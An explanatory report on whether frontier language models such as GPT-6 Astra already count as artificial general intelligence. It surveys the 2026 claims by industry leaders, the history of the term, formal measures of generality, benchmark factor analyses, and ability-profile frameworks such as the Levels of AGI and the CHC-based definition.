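# Whether frontier language models already count as artificial general intelligence, and what the answer changes in thinking about risk

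## The question and the claims that raised it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI with the breadth and competence of human thought. For most of its history, the term described something nobody had built. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, each said publicly that AGI was here. A few researchers had been saying so for years. Others replied that current systems still lack abilities any child has, or that the question can't be answered until someone settles what the term means.

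### Models and harnesses

The dispute is about language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first fit it to an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, reason at length before answering and use software tools. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label passes to newer models every few months. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the September claims, was trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

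A bare model takes in text, and nowadays images too, but only produces text. It cannot open a file or click a button, and it keeps no record of one conversation when the next begins. A harness, which is ordinary software wrapped around the model, adds these abilities. The harness sends the model the user's goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a request, such as to load a web page, and the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished, or until time or money runs out. An "agent" that fills in forms or books a tennis court is a model combined with a harness.

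Companies build and improve the model and the harness separately. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it had also updated the harness for its coding agent, Codex, and that the new model and harness together finished a set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. The harness can also change how capable a model looks. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning from move to move, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

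So anyone who asks whether "the model" is AGI has to choose whether to test it alone or with its harness. There is a fair case for including the harness, since a person who forgot every thought after acting on it would do badly too. But programmers can build their own understanding of a task into a harness, and then the score partly measures the programmers. That worry seems weak when the harness only returns the model's own earlier reasoning, but it is much stronger when someone has written the harness for one particular test.

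It is also easy to credit one system with another's achievements. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that, by OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. A company's systems may together do more than any product it has released, so a claim about one product needs evidence from that product.

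### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military automation and the risks of new technology, but almost nobody noticed. The people who popularized the phrase came up with it independently a few years later. The most detailed account is a Chinese one, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), which is second-hand and relies partly on the recollections of one participant, Shane Legg.

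By about 2000, on this account, people were using "artificial intelligence" even for chess programs and spam filters. John McCarthy had coined the term for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop with machines of full human intelligence in mind. In 2001 a group of researchers who still had that ambition set out to write a book but could not agree on a title. They rejected one that meant "real AI" and were lukewarm about "synthetic intelligence". Legg, who would later co-found DeepMind, suggested on the group's mailing list that they put "general" in the name, since the book was about machines with general abilities. Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later well known for his warnings about AI, also took part in the discussion. The group settled on "artificial general intelligence" in 2002. The book came out some years later, and a series of workshops under the same name began in 2006. As Legg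 remembers it, the group did not know who Gubrud was when he said in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used the phrase first. A check proved him right.

Ben Goertzel's account of the 1990s suggests why he and the other early figures wanted a separate name. Musser quotes him in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* on that lean period for the field, when anyone who talked of building "real thinking machines" was seen as a nutcase. The new name distinguished their goal from narrow systems, which do one task or a fixed set of tasks.

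The term originally set no standard for how good a general system had to be, or which humans it had to match. Goertzel regards the human level as "an arbitrary point" that machines would reach and then pass. The bar seems to have risen since. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best humans in virtually everything, or else have consciousness in mind. Much of the current disagreement comes from this change in meaning. Someone who has the 2002 contrast in mind can reasonably conclude from a program that writes code, drafts contracts and discusses history that AGI arrived some time ago, while someone who uses the later meaning thinks it is still far off.

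### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters at the launch briefing that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." The Israeli site ynet reports in *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* that he answered a direct question at the briefing with "for me personally, I think we're there." The AGI Society traces nearly the same words to an interview with the newsletter Stratechery.

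Brockman's other remarks that day were softer. He said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single big moment he once expected. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. He emphasized the model's ability to operate a computer as a person does, moving through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI. Brockman gave a hedged personal judgment, which headlines then presented as something closer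 to an announcement.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was blunter, writing on the social network X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) covered the post for Fox Business. Huang had said much the same in March, citing the popularity of OpenClaw, a software agent. On an earnings call in late August, he dismissed the milestone as senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* set these statements side by side. They are hard to reconcile unless Huang thinks AGI arrives one task at a time, in which case his use of the term no longer implies generality.

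Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society observed. Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but in the reported remarks he did not say whether Astra meets that description.

Both also speak for companies that gain if the public believes them. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, is preparing to sell shares on the stock market, according to the Australian publication Information Age. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the publication that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to go on raising money. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and supplies its chips. Huang wrote in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them, with 400,000 more due to come online. An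 interested party can still be right, and Brockman has presumably seen more of these systems than most of his critics. But neither man defined AGI in his statement, which leaves little to check, so the statements add little to the evidence from the models' performance.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been more skeptical of the term for some time. In 2025 he called AGI "not a super-useful term", as Fortune (2025) reported. Shortly before the Astra launch, he said on the Sources podcast that it was very poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term". He said that declaring AGI would not matter, and that OpenAI's staff talk much more about a continuous climb toward superintelligence than about whether they have crossed a threshold. Yet in the same conversation he said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

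He had been more definite about a week before the launch, when, according to Huxiu, he told *TIME* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80% of the way there. With Brockman's remarks, three OpenAI executives had given three different answers in roughly ten days. They had access to much the same evidence, so a good part of the difference must come from what each of them means by AGI.

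### Three answers

The replies to the September claims fall into three groups. One group makes what this report calls the arrival claim, that existing systems already are AGI. Brockman and Huang asserted it without much argument. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had come closer to giving a reason earlier in 2026, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the newest models from several companies were as smart as a person. His evidence, reported in TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, was that 99% of the time their answers were better than he would get from almost any expert he could consult. This is striking, but it covers only answers to one investor's questions and leaves out most of what people do besides answer questions. Other defenders, including Agüera y Arcas, have more careful arguments.

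Others say that frontier models are not yet AGI. Walsh said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. These are different complaints (gaps in everyday ability, wasteful learning, lack of originality), and progress on one need not bring progress on the others. Goertzel's remark could also support the opposite answer, since a system that does what an AI researcher can do, and does it faster, seems to meet a standard of human competence.

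Greg Kamradt, president of the organization that runs ARC-AGI-3, was also careful. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and said his group was not claiming it is AGI. Huxiu goes further and treats the disagreement itself as evidence for "not yet", arguing that it would have ended if AGI had really arrived. That doesn't follow, because people who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing however capable the systems become.

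The remaining answer is that the term AGI is too poorly defined to settle the question. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the public evidence does not show Astra to be AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it against. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with what tools and memory. A better model might meet Walsh's objection by passing every test he could set an eight-year-old, but no improvement in the model would answer Johnson's questions, which are about how AGI is defined and measured. Altman's complaints about the term put him near this position, although he has kept using it to say how close OpenAI is to AGI.

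The choice among these answers matters for risk because many warnings of catastrophe, forecasts and proposed rules treat the arrival of AGI as the point where the danger starts or the rule applies. If AGI has already arrived, or if nobody can say what would count as its arrival, those warnings and rules may rely on the wrong threshold.

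## What makes a system general rather than narrow

Generality is the range of tasks and situations a system can handle, while skill is how well it does each task. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but can do almost nothing else, so it has a lot of skill but little generality. Generality depends partly on skill, because someone has to decide how well a system must do a task for that task to count. A program that translates badly between ninety languages counts as handling all of them under a lenient standard but none under a strict one.

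Autonomy, the ability to act without someone directing each step, is different from generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated several systems on both. They placed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, one level above ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy because it played whole games without human direction, but two levels below for generality because it could only play Go.

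Consciousness is also separate from generality, though whether a general system has experiences may matter a great deal morally. In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, point out that nobody knows how to verify whether a system has experiences, and that finding out would not change how well it does on any task.

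### Five kinds of breadth and in-context learning

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call a system narrow when its developers explicitly trained it for each task it does. One of their examples is MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. In their view, adding more tasks does not make such a system general, because it still does only what its engineers intended.

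"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" identifies five kinds of breadth in frontier models. The models cover any topic that people have written about online. They do many tasks, from summarizing and translating to customer support. They work in several modalities, or kinds of input and output, usually text and images but sometimes audio, video or robot sensors. They converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between two languages even when the training data contained no translations from one to the other. They are also instructable, meaning a user can give a model a new task by describing it or showing a few examples.

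A large enough engineering team could imitate much of the first four by combining many narrow systems. Instructability is harder to imitate this way because the team would have to anticipate the instructions. This is presumably why Agüera y Arcas and Norvig single out in-context learning, the ability behind instructability, as especially meaningful for a general system.

In ordinary training, developers collect examples of a task, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the answers are right. In-context learning relies on examples in the model's input and doesn't change the weights. Suppose a shop makes up stock codes by its own rule, and an employee types three product names with their codes, then a fourth name without one. The model computes the next piece of text from everything typed so far, including the three pairs. Because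 training has shaped the weights to continue all sorts of patterned text, the most likely continuation is a code that follows the shop's rule. With three different examples, the same weights would have produced a different kind of answer. The model loses this ability when the examples are removed from the text, unless the harness puts them back.

Giving a model a few examples of a task in the prompt is called few-shot learning. In zero-shot learning, the user gives only a description. One of the essay's prompts asks for "equiantonyms", which it defines as opposites with the same number of letters. "Love" and "hate" would qualify.

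In-context learning extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to anything a user can describe. The essay makes a narrower claim, that frontier models are competent at nearly any information task that people can do, can pose and answer in ordinary language, and can score. This excludes physical work such as plumbing, and a good deal of office work for which nobody can say exactly what a good result would be.

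It is hard to tell how much the model is learning. The shop's rule may be new, but the training data surely contained thousands of other coding schemes, and the model may be recognizing a familiar kind of puzzle. The difference may not matter much for breadth, since a system that can recognize a vast number of tasks from a short description is broad either way. It matters more for predicting what the system will do with a task unlike anything in its training.

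### From Deep Blue to a model that writes its own tools

The contrast between narrow and general is clearest at the extremes. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a clear example of a narrow system. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is harder to classify than Deep Blue because "the system" could mean either the learning procedure or the trained player. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules of each. DeepMind used the same learning procedure for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and the chess network cannot play Go. So the trained player is about as narrow as Deep Blue, while the procedure is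 broader. This ambiguity rarely arises with people, because the person who learns chess also plays it and can go on to learn Go.

AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers trained it for that task, so it is narrow by the essay's definition, even though biologists use its predictions in work on drugs, enzymes and much else. But how general a system seems also depends heavily on how one counts tasks. AlphaFold has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and most people would call that one task done 200 million times. One could likewise say that a language model does one task, continuing text. People say that it does thousands because they sort its output by human purposes, such as drafting a contract or explaining a joke. That is a reasonable way to count, but it makes the measure of generality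 depend on human interests.

Suppose an insurance company trains a language model further to sort letters into twelve categories, and runs it inside software that accepts only a category label as output. In use, the model is as narrow as MYCIN. But much of its earlier general ability may remain in the weights, so that a different prompt or a little retraining would bring it back. Whether the model counts as narrow depends on how much change to its prompt or weights one allows, which matters for any rule that exempts narrow systems.

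Dividing systems into narrow and general makes chat models general, but it also groups together systems with very different abilities. The essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the chat models of 2023 general, and by its definition GPT-6 Astra is general too, though Astra can do a great many things that those models could not. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use levels from 0 to 5. At level 1 a system masters a single task, and at level 2 a family of related tasks such as board games. Level 3 covers several different domains, level 4 most domains of human cognitive work, and level 5 all of them. AlphaGo is at level 1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want more levels because people need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, presents their scale as a response to an influential framework by Morris and colleagues,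 which recognizes only narrow and general.

The distinction between general and narrow systems is hardest to apply to a model that writes and runs narrow tools, because one kind of system then contains the other. Suppose a user asks a frontier model to play chess at grandmaster level, and the model alone is not good enough. With a suitable harness, it can write or download a chess engine, feed it each position, and report its moves. The combined system plays better than any human, using a program as narrow as Deep Blue. If the engine counts as part of the system, then the system's breadth includes everything it can write a program for in the time allowed. If the engine doesn't count, then consistency seems to require testing human professionals without their software.

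### Legg and Hutter's measure

If generality comes in degrees, one would like a number for it. Shane Legg, who had suggested the word "general" to the 2001 book group, proposed one a few years later with Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

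Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent. It can be any rule that takes the history so far (what the agent has observed, done and received as reward) and gives the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins money for a correct guess.
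- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so 10 bits give a weight of 1/1,024 and 20 bits about one millionth.
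- Σ means that one multiplies reward by weight in each environment and adds up the results. The total, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want to credit agents that try simple explanations first.

The formula separates generality from skill. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so the formula gives it little weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations. Nine times in ten it repeats the action that has worked best so far, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it scores higher overall because it learns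 simple regularities in almost every environment.

Legg and Hutter's mathematical scale has no cut-off above which an agent counts as general. An agent that acts at random sits near the bottom, and AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no real computer could run, sits at the top. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would fall, but suspect that it might not be very high, because so much of the brain specializes in handling information from human senses.

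Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because K is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for the job would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Veness offered a workable substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but any such substitute tests an agent on only a sample of environments. The weighting is also odd. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The score therefore mostly reflects performance in very simple environments, even though it is meant to cover a "wide range of environments".

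The more serious problem is the choice of reference machine, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes. But here each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a 20-bit difference can change a weight a millionfold and reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this but expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

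In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing at all, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. On a machine where this environment has a very short program, it dominates the sum. A similar construction, with an environment that punishes whatever AIXI does first, brings AIXI's score close to zero. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but they had no satisfactory definition of a natural one. So the formula measures breadth only after someone has decided which environments count as simple.

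### LeCun, Hassabis and the choice of tasks

The doubt about where humans would fall on such a scale became a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported. LeCun argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans play badly because our memory is too small to search the enormous tree of possible moves.

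Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in what it learns. But he argued that brains and the large models behind today's AI are approximately Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program, so in principle they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He added that it is remarkable that humans invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

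Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, their finite memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. On this view, Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other humans. They would rather judge an AI system by its adaptability, meaning how quickly it learns new tasks and how many it can learn.

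Both arguments seem to prove too much. If the ability to learn anything given unlimited time and memory is enough for generality, an old desktop computer running a suitable learning program is general too. If generality is measured across all possible problems, a person and Deep Blue both score near zero, and the word no longer distinguishes them. The chess example is also mostly about skill, since people play worse than chess engines but can learn chess, then bridge, then surgery. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention in passing, is a better example of a gap in human breadth.

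Neither Hassabis nor LeCun was claiming that AGI had arrived. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. LeCun has since suggested that language models are not intelligent at all, because real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. That standard is easier to work with than his flat denial because it can be tested. If a model succeeded at in-context learning on tasks that were really new, that would be some evidence that it met the standard.

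LeCun's side is still right that "general" always means "general over some set of tasks", and people usually have in mind the tasks that humans care about. Majumdar (2026) formalizes this in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that the claim that a system is AGI is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing, memory, data, time and tools. Generality is then the system's average performance on tasks drawn at those frequencies. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) had proposed much the same definition in *On the Measure of a Model*.

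A system's generality score depends heavily on how often each kind of task occurs. A system that scores 0.9 on coding and 0.3 on legal drafting has a generality of 0.78 if 80% of the tasks are coding and the rest are legal drafting. If only 20% are coding, the same system's generality is 0.42. The average also hides how successes are distributed. A system that scores 0.5 on every task gets the same figure as one that is perfect on half the tasks and fails the rest. Dhar and colleagues therefore also look at how success falls as tasks get harder. They count a system as more general if it handles easy tasks reliably and fails beyond some level of difficulty than if its successes are scattered.

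Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, if the change adds tasks on which the system's performance collapses. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, and a system manages exactly 95%. If one in a thousand of the tasks is replaced, with tasks it fails taking the place of tasks it passes, its success rate falls to 94.9% and it no longer qualifies. A system at 99% would still qualify. In a case like this, the system loses its status because the definition has a cutoff, even though its performance has barely changed. Another of Majumdar's theorems is that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case. The same is true of almost any interesting property of what programs do, so this is not much of a problem for AGI in particular.

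### The general factor in benchmark scores

Another possible meaning of "general" comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying ability, *g*, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity that causes the correlations or only a summary of correlations that arise because different tests draw on overlapping skills.

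Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI. They test many models on several benchmarks and calculate how strongly the benchmark scores correlate across models. They then find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If one combination accounts for most of the variation, the benchmarks share a general factor. Researchers can also compare the factors with those from random data to see how many are more than noise.

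On the usual benchmarks, one factor nearly always accounts for most of the variation in models' scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews earlier work, including a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. A 2023 study of only 29 models had found three factors, the largest accounting for 33%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, from 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, though up to three factors passed the comparison with random data. Krakauer found 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks. The methods differ, so these percentages are not strictly comparable, but most are above the human range.

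*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is probably the most careful of these studies, as it fixed its hypotheses and thresholds before looking at the data. Zhu used the 96 model configurations on a July 2026 public leaderboard that had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and the work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu hid one work benchmark and predicted it from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than a single average score, explaining 81% of the variation against 77%. With a different family of prediction methods, the single score did better. One number seems to capture most of the differences between these models, though perhaps not all.

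A good part of the factor may just reflect when the models were released. Unlike human test-takers, models are successive versions of a product, and newer ones are better at nearly everything. Krakauer's 90% fell to 77% after the trend over time was removed. Zhu's 74.5% fell to 59.6%, although with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to more than 30 points. The factor remains after both adjustments. Removing the trend also removes real progress, so the adjusted figures are not necessarily the correct ones.

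Krakauer argues that the general factor has been breaking up since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. On four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from the year to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 on. The later group contains only four models, however, and Krakauer says the data cannot confirm a second factor. Zhu's much larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor, which makes a breakup look doubtful.

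The choice of tests makes a clearer difference to how unified a model's abilities look, much as its breadth depends on the set of tasks. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models the kind of cognitive tasks psychologists give people and found two dimensions, the first accounting for only 39% of the variation. Some relationships between tasks also differed from the human ones. For example, a working-memory correlation was 0.32 in people but 0.08 in models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation, and three were needed to describe the data. How strictly a model refuses requests had almost no relation to the factor that included truthfulness.

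Even a strong general factor would show only that models that beat their rivals on one test tend to beat them on others, not that any model has a broad range of abilities. The samples consist of language models trained on overlapping text by companies that try to raise all the well-known scores at once. Adding a few dozen chess engines and protein predictors would change the correlations greatly. The factor also cannot reveal a weakness that every model shares. If none of them could remember last week's conversation, they would all score zero on a test of it, and the correlations among the other tests would stay the same.

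## AGI defined by a profile of human abilities

Comparing models with people, one ability at a time, should expose shared weaknesses that comparing models only with one another can hide. Of the three main frameworks for doing this, two come from Google DeepMind and one from a large group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on breadth, which is either narrow or general. Partly in answer to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial, but thought that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet general enough at a useful level of performance.

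| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
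| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none (this would be superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate English speakers. To count as general at a given level, a system has to meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed. It does not have to perform physical tasks.

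In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the chat models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, such as mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. A September 2025 revision still shows no system at Competent AGI, but it keeps the 2023 examples and wording, so it isn't much evidence about the models of 2025. Forrester, a consultancy, called GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, but on its own four-stage scale.

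Krakauer reads the framework as denying current systems "any level of genuine AGI", though the label "Emerging AGI" suggests the opposite. Morris and colleagues avoid deciding whether Emerging AGI counts as AGI. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at level 1, Legg's original idea at about level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. The levels seem to me most useful when two people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they can find out whether they disagree about the systems or only about which level to call AGI.

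Morris and colleagues did not provide a benchmark for their framework, list the tasks that count, or say what share of them a system must pass. They guessed only that the share would be very high but short of 100%. A critic can refute a claimed level by finding things that people typically can do and the system can't. To support a claimed level, testers would need a large benchmark that they keep extending with new tasks.

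### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies tests for AGI. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental test scores correlate. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and divides those into dozens of narrow ones. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. The researchers chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points, and split the points among narrower tests. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI. One point for reasoning,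 for example, depends on a card-sorting task in which the test-taker has to work out an unstated rule from feedback alone.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | none |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | none |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | finding patterns (2), card sorting (1) |
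| Working memory | 2 | 4 | visual (3), auditory (2), cross-modal (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything (10) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | avoiding made-up facts (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | perception (2), reasoning (2), generation (1), scanning (1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | voice (1), speech sounds (1), rhythm (1), music (1) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | seven of the ten timed tests (7) |
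| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, 30 of them on tests where it scored zero. This mix of very strong and very weak abilities is a jagged profile. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the strong abilities are those that draw on vast training data. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest that the gaps exist because some brain functions shape behavior but are hard to infer from behavior alone, so a model learns little about them from records of what people do. They add that the benchmarks AI companies use seldom cover these functions, so the gaps often go unnoticed. Their explanation is a proposal, and they want new kinds of data to act on it.

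Some of the weights look arbitrary. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth one point, the same as planning a trip under several constraints. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, but modest changes to the weights don't change the total much. GPT-5 would score 60% without the speed tests, and 52% if long-term memory storage counted double.

Borrowing the list of abilities also has an advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with a structure that psychologists fixed in advance, so nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing how a system performs. But the tests were adapted to machines and the domains were weighted later, and the theory's long record with people does not validate those choices.

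### Adding the scores or multiplying them

Because Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. They acknowledge that a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90% despite having a form of amnesia. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be zero for that system because one of its scores is zero. It is also zero for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

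Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that includes both methods:

A(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s's are a system's scores on n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1, A(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses even more. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, these three means are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of A(p) over p from −1 to 1.

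On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. The system with nine perfect abilities and no memory storage would score a little under 40%. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down, and so reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is zero. The 24% would fall only to roughly 22% with a true zero.

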